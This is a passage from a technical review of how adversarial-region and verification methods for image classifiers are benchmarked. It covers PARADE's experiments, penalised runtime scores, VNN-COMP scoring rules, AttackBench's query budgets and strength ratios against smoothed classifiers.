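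The hardware may matter too. Liu and colleagues ran their own experiments on a graphics processor, while Dimitrov and colleagues ran theirs on a 16-core CPU. A method designed around large matrix operations could do much more work in 200 seconds on a graphics processor, and PARADE might not speed up by the same factor.

The network's training might also affect the comparison. Liu and colleagues found that on normally trained MNIST networks, the average width was only 13% to 18% larger when each pixel had its own width than when all pixels shared one. On adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images, it was 2.4 to 2.8 times as large. The PARADE comparison used only one network, so it can't show how the two methods would rank across both kinds.

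In the 2020 version of the work, Dimitrov and colleagues compared their method with Polaris, an older region-finding method, without matching runtimes. They used 20 mortgage records and varied two features so that they could calculate areas exactly. Polaris took 329 seconds on average and found regions with a median area of 7.9. With the DeepPoly verifier, the new method took 105 seconds, about a third as long, and the median area was slightly smaller, at 7.3. With a tighter verifier, it took 396 seconds, 20% longer than Polaris, and the median area was about twice as large, at 16.5. Neither version beats Polaris on both measures, though doubling the area for 20% more time seems worthwhile.

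In that experiment, the new method started from a box drawn around the regions Polaris had already found, enlarged by 5% in each direction. A user without Polaris's output would need another way to get a starting box, and the total runtime should include the time that takes.

### Failures and time limits in an average

PARADE's published times are averages over all attackable pairs, including those where the method failed. In the row used for the sweep, the baseline failed on 44 of 46 pairs, so its 435-second average comes almost entirely from failed runs. Including failures probably does little harm here, because the baseline checks a fixed number of pieces whether or not they verify. It can mislead with other methods, because one that gives up after ten seconds on every hard pair gets a shorter average than one that keeps working until the evaluator stops it.

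If the evaluator stops a run at a 300-second limit, we know only that it would have taken longer than 300 seconds, and it might never have finished. Leaving such runs out of the average makes the comparison less accurate, as published results show. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three methods for inferring models of timed systems, labelled TOT, TCT and CL, on 240 random problems with a 300-second limit. The table below includes the average over solved problems, calculated from the other published figures.

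| Method | Solved, of 240 | Average over solved problems, in seconds | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 19.6 | 196 | 385 | 1,895 |
| TCT | 175 | 20.8 | 96 | 178 | 828 |
| CL | 213 | 23.3 | 54 | 88 | 358 |

TOT has the shortest average runtime when each method's average covers only the problems it solved, but it solved fewer than half as many as CL. CL's average is probably higher because it also solved harder problems, which take longer.

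A median can also hide timeouts. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a tool for tuning algorithms automatically, reports that minimising the median runtime produced settings that timed out on a large share of the problems. If that share is below half, the timeouts need not affect the median.

The last three columns give the usual remedy, the penalised average runtime (PAR). It counts each timeout as k times the limit T:

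PAR-k = (total time on solved problems + k · T · number of timeouts) / number of problems

With k = 1, a run stopped at the time limit counts the same as one that finished just before it. Larger values of k penalise stopped runs more. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), a report on an evaluation of logic solvers, uses k = 2, so a solver that misses the 900-second limit is scored as taking 1,800 seconds. The report finds the score especially useful for distinguishing between solvers that solve the same number of problems.

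*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* takes the unchanged order at k = 1, 2 and 10 as a sign that the comparison is robust, but the order could not have changed. Raising k by one adds T times a method's share of timeouts to its score. CL has the lowest PAR-1 and the fewest timeouts, so it stays ahead for every larger k. TCT stays ahead of TOT for the same reason. Varying k is informative only when the method with the better PAR-1 has more timeouts.

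### When the ranking depends on the limit

Changing the time limit is a harder test. Suppose two methods try to verify the same ten pairs. Method A verifies six in 20 seconds each and never succeeds on the other four. Method B verifies nine in 200 seconds each and never succeeds on the tenth.

| Time limit | Verified, A / B | PAR-1, A / B | PAR-2, A / B | PAR-10, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 6 / 0 | 52 / 100 | 92 / 200 | 412 / 1,000 |
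| 300 s | 6 / 9 | 132 / 210 | 252 / 240 | 1,212 / 480 |
| 1,000 s | 6 / 9 | 412 / 280 | 812 / 380 | 4,012 / 1,180 |

A wins on every measure with a time limit of 100 seconds, and B does with a limit of 1,000 seconds. At 300 seconds, B has the higher count and the better PAR-2 and PAR-10, but A has the better PAR-1. A paper that reported only one limit could therefore show either method winning, depending on the limit, even if all its numbers were correct.

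The table also shows a fault in the penalised average. B's PAR-10 improves from 1,000 to 480 when the limit rises from 100 to 300 seconds, then worsens to 1,180 at 1,000 seconds, although the method is the same. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, point out that a penalised average can fall as the limit rises because fewer runs time out, and that the size of the penalty is arbitrary. Scores from experiments with different limits or problems are therefore not comparable. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) gives a similar warning about PAR-10 across sets of problems.

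Graham and colleagues argue that evaluators should first decide how much a solution is worth depending on when it arrives, then score methods by the average value they deliver. If a solution is worth the same at any time before a known deadline and nothing afterwards, the right score is the number of problems solved by the deadline. If computing time costs money, the score should subtract that cost from the value of the solution. Under this approach, the PAR-1 score is equivalent to subtracting the cost of time while giving a solution no value, which would be odd for anyone running a verifier.

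When Graham and colleagues rescored one track of a 2021 competition for logic solvers, each of their value functions produced a different top three. Their approach requires the evaluator to know how quickly an answer loses value over time, but research on adversarial regions rarely has an obvious deadline.

Plotting the number solved against time lets readers pick the limit that suits their purpose. For every time t, the curve gives the number of pairs that a method has verified within t seconds each. In the invented example, A's curve rises to six at 20 seconds and stays there, while B's stays at zero until 200 seconds and then rises to nine. A therefore has the higher count at limits from 20 seconds up to 200 seconds, and B has the higher count from 200 seconds on. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the ranking is the same at every limit shown.

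Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) publish curves of this kind in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They measured start-up times from 0.9 to 14.2 seconds across the tools, so the left end of such a plot may reflect how fast a program loads more than how well it verifies.

Curves can't correct faulty timing. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* describes a published comparison of two tuning tools in which a bug affected only one of them. The code meant to stop overlong runs left them going in the background, sometimes for days, which gradually slowed the machine. Because of a separate typing error, that tool's successes on about half the problems were recorded as timeouts.

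Each point in the sweep over c comes from a separate set of runs at a different setting and is plotted at their average time, so the points do not form a solved-against-time curve. Some of the 42 regions at c = 0.65 may have taken 200 seconds and others 1,000, so an evaluator cannot tell from the published average of 441 seconds how many would be found within 300 seconds. To draw the curve, an evaluator needs the time and region size for each pair. The evaluator could then draw one curve for regions above 1,000 images and another for a much higher threshold, such as 10^100. Both c = 0.75 and c = 0.85 would end at 44 regions on the first plot, but c = 0.85 would probably end higher on the second, where the extra 286 seconds per pair would show up as a gain.

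## Common budgets and scoring rules in competitions and benchmarks

When the people who propose a method also choose how long each method runs, as Dimitrov and colleagues did, readers have to trust that they chose fairly. Competitions and shared benchmarks fix the budget in advance for every method. The main competition for verifiers is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, limits how many times an attack may use the network rather than how long it may run.

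### Time limits and machines in VNN-COMP

An instance in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property might be that the network correctly labels every image within distance ε of a particular image of a digit. A tool can report that the property holds, supply a counterexample, or give no answer. Related instances form a benchmark. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in a secondary track.

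Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits may total at most six hours. This allows six instances of an hour each, or 100 of 3.6 minutes. A benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance has 186 instances at 116 seconds each, and one on sentence classification has 1,080 at 20 seconds each. The proposer therefore chooses the point on the solved-against-time curve at which tools are compared, and some proposers also enter tools. The team behind the tool CORA contributed a benchmark with short limits to encourage fast verification. The participants have some control over this, since a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of them vote for it.

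Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), and the other two have fewer processors but include a GPU. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start, using trivially small networks, and adjust its time limits accordingly. Without the adjustment, NNV, the slowest tool to start in 2025, would have had less than six seconds left on a 20-second instance.

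### One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" earns nothing. There is no bonus for answering faster within the time limit. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) used the same point values a year earlier.

A wrong answer cancels the 150 points earned by 15 correct ones, so a tool with 15 right answers and one wrong one scores the same as a tool that timed out on all 16 instances. If an answer is right with probability p, submitting it gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when p is above 15/16, or 93.75%.

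On each benchmark, the organisers then divide every tool's points by the highest total any tool achieved and multiply by 100, and they add up the resulting benchmark scores. This gives every benchmark the same weight, so an instance counts for much more in a small benchmark than in a large one. In the 2026 edition, one benchmark on control systems has 12 instances, while the sentence benchmark still has 1,080. If the best tool solves everything, a correct answer is worth 8.3 points on the first and 0.09 on the second. A tool with 11 right answers and one wrong one on the smaller benchmark would have 110 − 150 = −40 points before scaling, so one error would outweigh all its correct answers.

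The results show that a negative benchmark total counts as zero, although the written rules don't cover this case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list a tool called ACT with 65 right and seven wrong answers on one benchmark, which total −400 points, but its benchmark score is 0. This floor prevents one very bad benchmark from ruining a tool's whole result, but once a tool has reached zero on a benchmark, further errors there don't lower its score.

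### When tools disagree

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation is judged correct if and only if its counterexample is valid. This is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, whereas tools don't have to supply a checkable proof that a property holds. However, a false claim that a property holds still earns 10 points if no rival finds a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

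Counterexamples proved difficult to check. In a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) explained that some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, and different hardware can round intermediate results differently. The organisers therefore published two sets of scores. In one, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property exactly when the organisers run it. The other allows a tolerance of one millionth.

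| Tool | Score, exact / tolerant | Correct answers, exact / tolerant | Wrong answers, exact / tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 / 1,600.0 | 2,575 / 2,575 | 0 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 / 1,360.1 | 2,437 / 2,425 | 5 / 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 / 1,218.5 | 2,092 / 2,090 | 0 / 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 / 954.6 | 1,872 / 1,854 | 2 / 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 / 697.3 | 1,101 / 1,082 | 0 / 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 / 740.8 | 1,596 / 1,596 | 0 / 0 |
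| SobolBox | 593.3 / 529.0 | 1,439 / 1,057 | 55 / 437 |

NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place because of 19 instances where NNV reported that the property holds and the tolerant check treats that answer as wrong. Each one lowers NNV's score by 160 points before scaling, because NNV loses the 10 points it had earned and receives a penalty of 150. The 19 instances are 1.7% of its correct answers, but its final score falls by 12%. The published counts don't show whose counterexamples overturned these answers, since every tool has the same number of accepted counterexamples under both checks.

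The exact check seems fairer to NNV, because a counterexample that needs a tolerance may not violate the property. In that case, NNV lost 160 points for a correct result.

The table also shows how much a tool's score depends on its rivals. α,β-CROWN has the same number of correct answers under both checks and no wrong ones, yet it gains 33 points under the tolerant check. A rival with the highest total on some benchmark must have lost points there, which lowered the number that α,β-CROWN's points are divided by. NNV's place under the exact check is also partly due to the scaling. It has the fewest correct answers of the seven tools but competed on 15 benchmarks, compared with 11 for nnenum and nine for SobolBox.

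SobolBox is an unusual entry because it searches for violations without proving anything, and reports that the property holds if its estimate of the possible outputs contains none. In the 2026 report, its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Under the exact check in 2025, it had 1,122 correct answers of this kind and 55 wrong answers in all, so it was right at least 95.3% of the time, just above the 93.75% needed to gain points by guessing. Under the tolerant check, it had 740 correct and 437 wrong, about 63%. Its score fell by only 64 points, but without the floor at zero, the 382 extra errors would have lowered it by several hundred.

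### The 2026 edition

Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for borderline counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers run the network with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but no other tool loses any. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn 10 points. This is a reasonable compromise, since a tool no longer loses 150 points because of a rounding error.

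The competition grew to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck, a new tool that its team built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279. PyRAT was third with 1,814 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,726. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers and PyRAT gave none, which may explain the gap between them.

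The six-hour cap is still in the rules, but two of the main benchmarks exceeded it, with total limits of 11.5 and 15 hours.

One of the new entries is a deliberately simple baseline called SuperSimple. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN. Most of the difference was in proofs, since SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Counting all solved instances together therefore makes verifiers look more alike than they are, because an ordinary attack can solve many of those instances.

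Another addition addresses the opposite problem, a lack of difficult instances. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on 60,000 robustness properties of six networks, and about 5% timed out. The benchmark takes ten instances from each network, including three that timed out. The 60 instances therefore vary widely in difficulty, but the share a tool solves no longer estimates the share it would solve on ordinary test images. The selection also defines difficulty by the weaknesses of α,β-CROWN, so a tool with different weaknesses could look better on these instances than on a random sample.

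### What a single ranking hides

Suppose tool A solves 90 of 100 instances, and B solves 85, all of which A also solves. C solves only 30, but eight of them are instances that A can't solve. Someone with enough computing time to run two tools should choose A and C, even though C ranks last, because together they solve 98 instances, while A and B together solve only 90.

The competition shows some signs of this. In 2026, nnenum and SobolBox finished 11th and 12th overall, but both scored 100 on a benchmark of neural network controllers, so no tool beat them there. α,β-CROWN lost 56 points over the 24 main benchmarks, so at least one rival outscored it on at least one of them. The order also depends on whether the user wants counterexamples or proofs. n2v finished eighth overall, but fourth by number of counterexamples and tenth by number of proofs.

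α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 main instances without a correct answer, so adding other tools could raise its total by at most 6.2 percentage points. In the secondary track, it scored 600 out of 600, so it was best or tied for best on all six benchmarks. Complementary tools seem to matter more to someone choosing between the weaker tools, or working on one special kind of network, than to someone who can already run the winner. The organisers publish the results for each instance, which would show which pairs of tools cover the most instances.

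### A query budget for attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The implementations came from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. Each attack may make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps.

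To enforce the limit, Cinà and colleagues wrap the network in software that counts the passes. Once an image has used up its budget, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example found during the run, because some attacks return the last image they produced even if an earlier one was better.

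On one CIFAR-10 network, the DeepRobust library's version of PGD had a success rate of 9.5% but scored 67.6% on AttackBench's measure of quality. The attack probably found many good adversarial examples but failed to return them.

Some attacks look for the closest adversarial example, while others, such as PGD, only search within a fixed distance ε. To compare them, AttackBench runs the second kind at ten values of ε for each image, doubling or halving ε at first, then narrowing down the smallest value that works. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 steps. This puts PGD at a disadvantage compared with its normal use, where an evaluator tests one ε and could spend all 1,000 steps on it.

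### The optimality score

The quality measure is called optimality. For each distance ε, let ρ(ε) be the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when the attack may move them by up to ε. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. Cinà and colleagues also draw a best-known curve, ρ*, using the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. If ε₀ is the distance at which ρ* reaches zero, then

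optimality = ∫(ρ(0) − ρ(ε)) dε / ∫(ρ(0) − ρ*(ε)) dε, with both integrals running from 0 to ε₀.

An attack that matches the best-known distance on every image scores 100%. One that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

For example, if four correctly classified images have best-known distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then ε₀ is 0.8. The denominator is the average of 0.8 minus each distance, which is 0.3. If an attack succeeds on every image and matches the best distances except on the first, where it needs 0.5 instead of 0.2, the numerator is the average of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. That is 0.225, so the optimality is 75%. A second attack that matches the first three distances but fails on the fourth image scores 100%, because that image contributes nothing to either integral.

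The attack with the lower success rate therefore has the higher optimality. This effect is extreme with four images and much smaller, though still present, with thousands. Missing an easy image lowers optimality much more than missing a hard one, so optimality is a good measure of how closely an attack traces the whole curve but a poor test of whether it can break the most robust images.

The ranking averages each attack's optimality over all networks for a dataset. The table lists the leading attacks under four distance measures. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed values and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes.

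| Norm | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Leader on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD-t, 97.6% | APGD-t, 99.2% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and APGD-t runs it against several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. No leading attack uses a fixed step size. Cinà, one of AttackBench's authors, is also the first author of σ-zero, and another helped to write DDN. This needn't have biased the results, since the same counter is used for all attacks and the code is public. But AttackBench uses each implementation's default settings, and developers of other attacks might have chosen different ones. VNN-COMP lets each team choose its own settings.

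The averages hide how attacks complement each other, just as a ranking does for verifiers. Under the ℓ2 norm, the ALMA attack is first or tied for first on two of the five CIFAR-10 networks, with 98.9% and 98.4%. It drops to 37.6% on a network designed to give attackers misleading gradients, which lowers its average to about 76% and keeps it out of the top five. It is certainly worth trying on a network that resembles either of the first two. No attack averages 100%, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining attacks would give better evaluations.

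### The same attack in different libraries

Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm, the original APGD code scores 90.9%, and the version in the ART library scores about 26%. The main difference is that ART by default restarts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the budget at large values of ε before the search gets to small ones. Because the budget is fixed, the extra restarts weaken the attack, although they would normally strengthen it.

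The original code isn't always the best version of an attack. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original scores 39.1%, compared with 97% for the version in AdvLib, a library by two of AttackBench's authors. The two use different loss functions by default. For PGD under the ℓ2 norm, AdvLib has the weaker version. On one CIFAR-10 network, it scores 29.4%, compared with 94.9% for the TorchAttacks version, but both succeed on every image, so success rates alone wouldn't show the difference.

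Some implementations waste part of the budget. ART's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and the original code for the FAB attack compute the gradients of two class scores separately, so they need two backward passes where one would do.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. The errors they describe cause crashes:

- The original code for an attack called BB stops if any of its starting images is not already misclassified.
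- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch when a label equals the number of classes, because it looks for a class that doesn't exist.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes with the ℓ1 norm.
- FMN in the Foolbox library crashes with the ℓ0 norm, when it moves an image back into the permitted range.

Unlike a crash, ART's default of five restarts produces no error message, so someone who used ART's version as a baseline could report a large improvement over APGD that came entirely from this setting.

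### Seconds, queries and hardware cost

A query budget gives the same result on any hardware, so researchers can add a new attack to AttackBench without repeating the old experiments on the same machine. Runtimes from different machines can't be compared directly, and even on one machine they depend heavily on the code. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a certified defence, the AdvLib and Foolbox versions of PGD for the ℓ∞ norm each made 999 forward and 989 backward passes and had almost the same optimality, but AdvLib took 2.8 seconds and Foolbox took 28.3.

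This is probably because only AdvLib can use a different ε for each image in a batch. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time, several leading attacks took similar times, between 8.8 and 12.4 seconds. The tenfold gap therefore seems to come more from the software than from the attack method, and a time limit would have penalised PGD because of the library used to run it.

Query counts exclude work outside the network. On the same CIFAR-10 network, ART's Carlini–Wagner attack made slightly fewer passes than AdvLib's PGD but took 392 seconds, 140 times as long. Forward and backward passes also count equally towards the budget, although a backward pass usually takes more computation.

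This gap is much worse for methods that call a verifier. PARADE spends much of its time computing bounds, and AttackBench's counter would not register calls to an outside verifier. Two region-finding methods could make 1,000 passes each while one also spent an hour on proofs. An evaluator could count an interval bound as two passes, following the estimate of Gowal and colleagues, but tighter verifiers have no fixed equivalent in passes. With branch and bound, a single call might bound one box or thousands of pieces. For these methods, time on a stated machine is the better budget.

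Comparing methods at equal hardware cost is useful when they suit different machines. Under VNN-COMP's rule, the method of Liu and colleagues could have run on a GPU and PARADE on a CPU, at the same rental price. The rule still favours some designs, since ten of the 13 tools in 2026, including the top eight, ran on a GPU machine. It also depends on Amazon's prices and leaves out the cost of commercial software, such as MATLAB or the optimiser Gurobi, which several tools need.

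For smoothed classifiers, evaluators must also decide what counts as one query, because each answer takes many passes through the base network. If an attack uses 100 noisy copies of the image per step, 1,000 steps take 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes. If AttackBench's limit of 2,000 were applied to forward and backward passes through the base network, the same attack would get ten steps. Certifying one image with the usual 100,100 copies would take about 50 times that limit.

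Passes through the base network are a fairer unit than queries to the smoothed classifier. Counting queries treats an attack that uses 1,000 noisy copies of the image per step the same as one that uses ten, although the first does 100 times as much work and gets a much less noisy gradient. The count should also include the passes used to compute any certificates during the attack.

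## Measuring strength against a smoothed classifier and excluding robust images

In a third experiment, Dimitrov and colleagues test how well each method's adversarial examples work against a defence, which the number and size of the regions it proves do not show. They build the examples against an ordinary network f, then measure how strongly those examples fool g, the smoothed classifier made from f. They report that PARADE's examples are two to six times as strong as those from the alternative methods.

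The five networks have the same architectures as in the pixel-intensity experiment, but Dimitrov and colleagues trained them on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. A smoothed classifier needs this training because a network trained without noisy images may misclassify them.

### From an image to a strength ratio

For each image, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run 500 PGD attacks on f within some ℓ2 distance of the image. Search for the smallest distance at which at least 10% of the attacks succeed. This is the adversarial distance, R'.
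2. Drop the image if R' is more than 33% larger than R, the certified radius of g at that image.
3. Build a provably adversarial box for f with PARADE and take its middle point. If the point is further than R' from the image, move it back to that distance. Do the same for the uniform-shrinking baseline.
4. Certify g at these two points and at the individual PGD attacks. The certified radius of the wrong class is the adversarial radius, R_adv.
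5. Divide every R_adv by PARADE's, then average the ratios over the images.

The 10% rule in the first step is a compromise. With a very small R', f might have too few adversarial examples nearby to form a dense region, but nearly any attack would work if R' were very large.

R_adv measures how robust g's wrong answer is. An attacked image with an R_adv of 0.06 stays misclassified under any further change of up to 0.06. This measure suits PARADE, which aims for adversarial examples that survive small disturbances, but it is separate from whether g is wrong at all. At σ = 0.15, the wrong class needs about 66% of the noisy votes for an R_adv of 0.06 and about 53% for an R_adv of 0.01. The first attack is "six times as strong", but g's most common answer is wrong in both cases. The practical difference appears when predictions are sampled. With 1,000 noisy copies, the classifier would almost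 always return the wrong class for the first image and would usually abstain on the second.

### Why the middle of a box might fool g

The proof covers every point in the box, but it gives almost no information about g's votes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 typically moves a pixel value by about 38 of its 255 levels, while the boxes in the pixel-intensity experiment allowed an average of less than two levels per value on several networks. Practically every noisy copy therefore lands outside a box of that size.

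Dimitrov and colleagues conjecture that PARADE's examples do well because adversarial examples are denser around them. This is plausible because a box that a verifier can prove adversarial is probably well inside the adversarial region. A point deep inside should keep more of its wrong votes under noise than one that PGD has just pushed over the boundary.

The baseline partly tests this. Uniform shrinking moves opposite sides of the starting box in by the same amount, so the middle point should stay where it was. The baseline's R_adv is therefore roughly the strength of the middle of all the PGD attacks, which an attacker could find without a verifier. Any advantage PARADE has over the baseline comes from where its shrinking moves the middle point, which depends on information from the verifier.

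### A limit on strength for every image kept

Because certified balls for different classes cannot overlap, an attacked image is at least R + R_adv from the original. Every attack in this experiment is also within R' of it, which gives

R_adv ≤ R' − R ≤ 0.33R

for every image that survives the exclusion. This assumes that the same smoothed classifier, with the same σ, supplies both radii.

The certified radius of the wrong answer is therefore at most a third of that of the right one. If the original image gets 90% of the votes at σ = 0.15, then R is 0.19 and no attack can achieve an R_adv above 0.063, which corresponds to a vote of about 66%. This setting is much more restrictive than Shadow Attack's, which has no limit on distance.

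The formula also shows that the exclusion rule leaves in some images that can't be scored. If R' is smaller than R, f has adversarial examples within R' but g provably has none, so every method has an R_adv of zero and the ratio is zero divided by zero. Dimitrov and colleagues do not explain what happens to these images. The average can be meaningful only for images with R' between R and 1.33R, a narrow band.

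The published table gives only ratios, with PARADE fixed at 1.00, so a reader can't tell whether PARADE's R_adv is close to the limit of R' − R or a small fraction of it. Suppose R is 0.60 and R' is 0.75, which makes the limit 0.15. If PARADE's R_adv is 0.12 and a typical individual attack's is 0.03, the ratio is 0.25 and PARADE reaches 80% of the limit. If the values are 0.012 and 0.003, the ratio is the same but PARADE reaches only 8% of the limit. Dividing R_adv by R' − R would give an absolute score for each method from numbers the experiment already produces.

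### Two reasons for the same exclusion

Dimitrov and colleagues give two different reasons for dropping images whose R' exceeds R by more than 33%. In the main text, they treat these images as too hard to attack, writing that they "consider them robust to attacks". In the appendix, they treat them as too easy, writing that the exclusion removed trivial attacks, where the image is attackable for most classes on g.

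The two could be compatible. An image may be hard to attack at short range, which makes R' large, and then easy to attack once the experiment allows that larger distance. But the reasons lead to different expectations about bias:

- If the excluded images are too easy, all the methods would probably do well on them and the ratios would be close to 1. Excluding them makes PARADE's average advantage look larger.
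- If they are too hard, the effect could go either way. PARADE might fail on some of them, in which case the exclusion hides its failures. Or it might be the only method that succeeds, in which case the exclusion hides its best results.

The word "robust" is also misleading for many of these images, because the rule depends on the ratio of R' to R. For example, suppose two images both have an R' of 0.60. If g certifies one at 0.50, R' is 20% larger than R and the image is kept. If g certifies the other at only 0.30, R' is twice R and the image is excluded. The excluded image has the weaker certificate, and f is equally hard to attack at both.

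The 33% threshold is strict compared with the distances at which other attacks on smoothed classifiers succeed. Cohen and colleagues' PGD-style attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 succeeded on 17% of images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R. Their attack was not strong, and the figures may well differ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they suggest that the threshold keeps images where g is hard to fool and drops many where an attacker would have a reasonable chance. This fits the appendix's explanation better than the main text's.

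Neither passage gives the number of images excluded. Dimitrov and colleagues describe the ratios as averages over the first 100 test images, but the averages can cover only the images that remain after exclusion, which could be 80 or 8 for any of the networks. There are no error bars either. The missing count is the most serious gap in the experiment, and one extra row in the table would have filled it.

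### Six invented images at three thresholds

The six images below are invented to show how much the threshold could matter. The last two columns give the average individual attack's R_adv as a fraction of PARADE's, under two assumptions about the images with a large R'.

| Image | R | R' | R' above R by | Ratio if distant images are easy | Ratio if only PARADE does well on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
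| A | 0.60 | 0.63 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 8% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.52 | 30% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.56 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.57 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The next table gives the average ratio at each threshold. The inverse, in brackets, is how many times as strong PARADE would appear to be.

| Exclude if R' exceeds R by more than | Images kept | Average if distant images are easy | Average if only PARADE does well |
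|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.15 (6.7×) | 0.15 (6.7×) |
| 33% | 4 | 0.25 (4.0×) | 0.25 (4.0×) |
| 100% | 6 | 0.45 (2.2×) | 0.18 (5.5×) |

The attacks are the same in every row, but PARADE's apparent advantage varies from 2.2 to 6.7 times. At 33%, the two assumptions give the same result, so a reader can't tell from that row alone which is true. In the second case, the exclusion works against PARADE, so there is no reason to assume that the threshold was chosen to flatter it.

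If PARADE had no certificate for the wrong class on image E but some individual attack did, the ratio would require dividing by zero. Excluding the image avoids having to choose a separate rule for such failures.

It would be easy to check how sensitive the real results are to the threshold. The experiment already computes R' and R for each image, so the authors could plot the ratio against R'/R, or report the averages and the number of images kept at several thresholds. If the ratio stayed near 0.25 from 10% to 100%, that would settle most of these doubts.

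### The published ratios

The table gives the average ratio for each network, with the inverse in brackets. The 95th-percentile attack is stronger than 95% of the individual attacks on the image.

| Network | Uniform-shrinking baseline | Mean individual attack | 95th-percentile individual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8×200 | 0.55 (1.8×) | 0.29 (3.4×) | 0.53 (1.9×) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.38 (2.6×) | 0.16 (6.3×) | 0.44 (2.3×) |
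| MNIST ConvBig | 0.59 (1.7×) | 0.18 (5.6×) | 0.51 (2.0×) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 0.53 (1.9×) | 0.48 (2.1×) | 0.61 (1.6×) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.26 (3.8×) | 0.25 (4.0×) | 0.37 (2.7×) |

The claim of "2× to 6×" matches the column for the mean individual attack. PARADE's advantage is smaller against the 95th-percentile attack, at about 1.6 to 2.7 times, and against the baseline, at 1.7 to 3.8 times. PARADE is ahead in every cell of the table, so only the size of its lead over these alternatives is in doubt.

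Dimitrov and colleagues note that the baseline also mostly beats the mean individual attack, and they take this as support for their explanation about density. The results on the MNIST networks support it, since the baseline there is about two to three times as strong as the mean attack. On the CIFAR-10 networks it is barely ahead, at 0.53 against 0.48 and 0.26 against 0.25. Because the baseline's point is roughly the middle of the attacks, most of the gain on MNIST may come from averaging many attacks, with PARADE then adding to it. On CIFAR-10, averaging seems to contribute little, and nearly all the gain seems to come from PARADE's own shrinking.

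Inverting an average ratio to get a multiple, as in "2× to 6×", is slightly unfair to PARADE. If the ratios on two images are 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5, which gives "2×". But PARADE is 10 times as strong on one image and 1.1 times as strong on the other, an average of 5.6. The inverse of an average ratio never exceeds the average of the inverses. Reporting the median ratio and its spread would avoid the problem.

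### The best of many attacks

The mean individual attack is a weak baseline, because an attacker who has run PGD 500 times can try all the results on g and keep the strongest. PARADE also draws on many attacks, since it fits its starting box around them. A fairer test would compare its single output with the strongest of those attacks instead of their mean.

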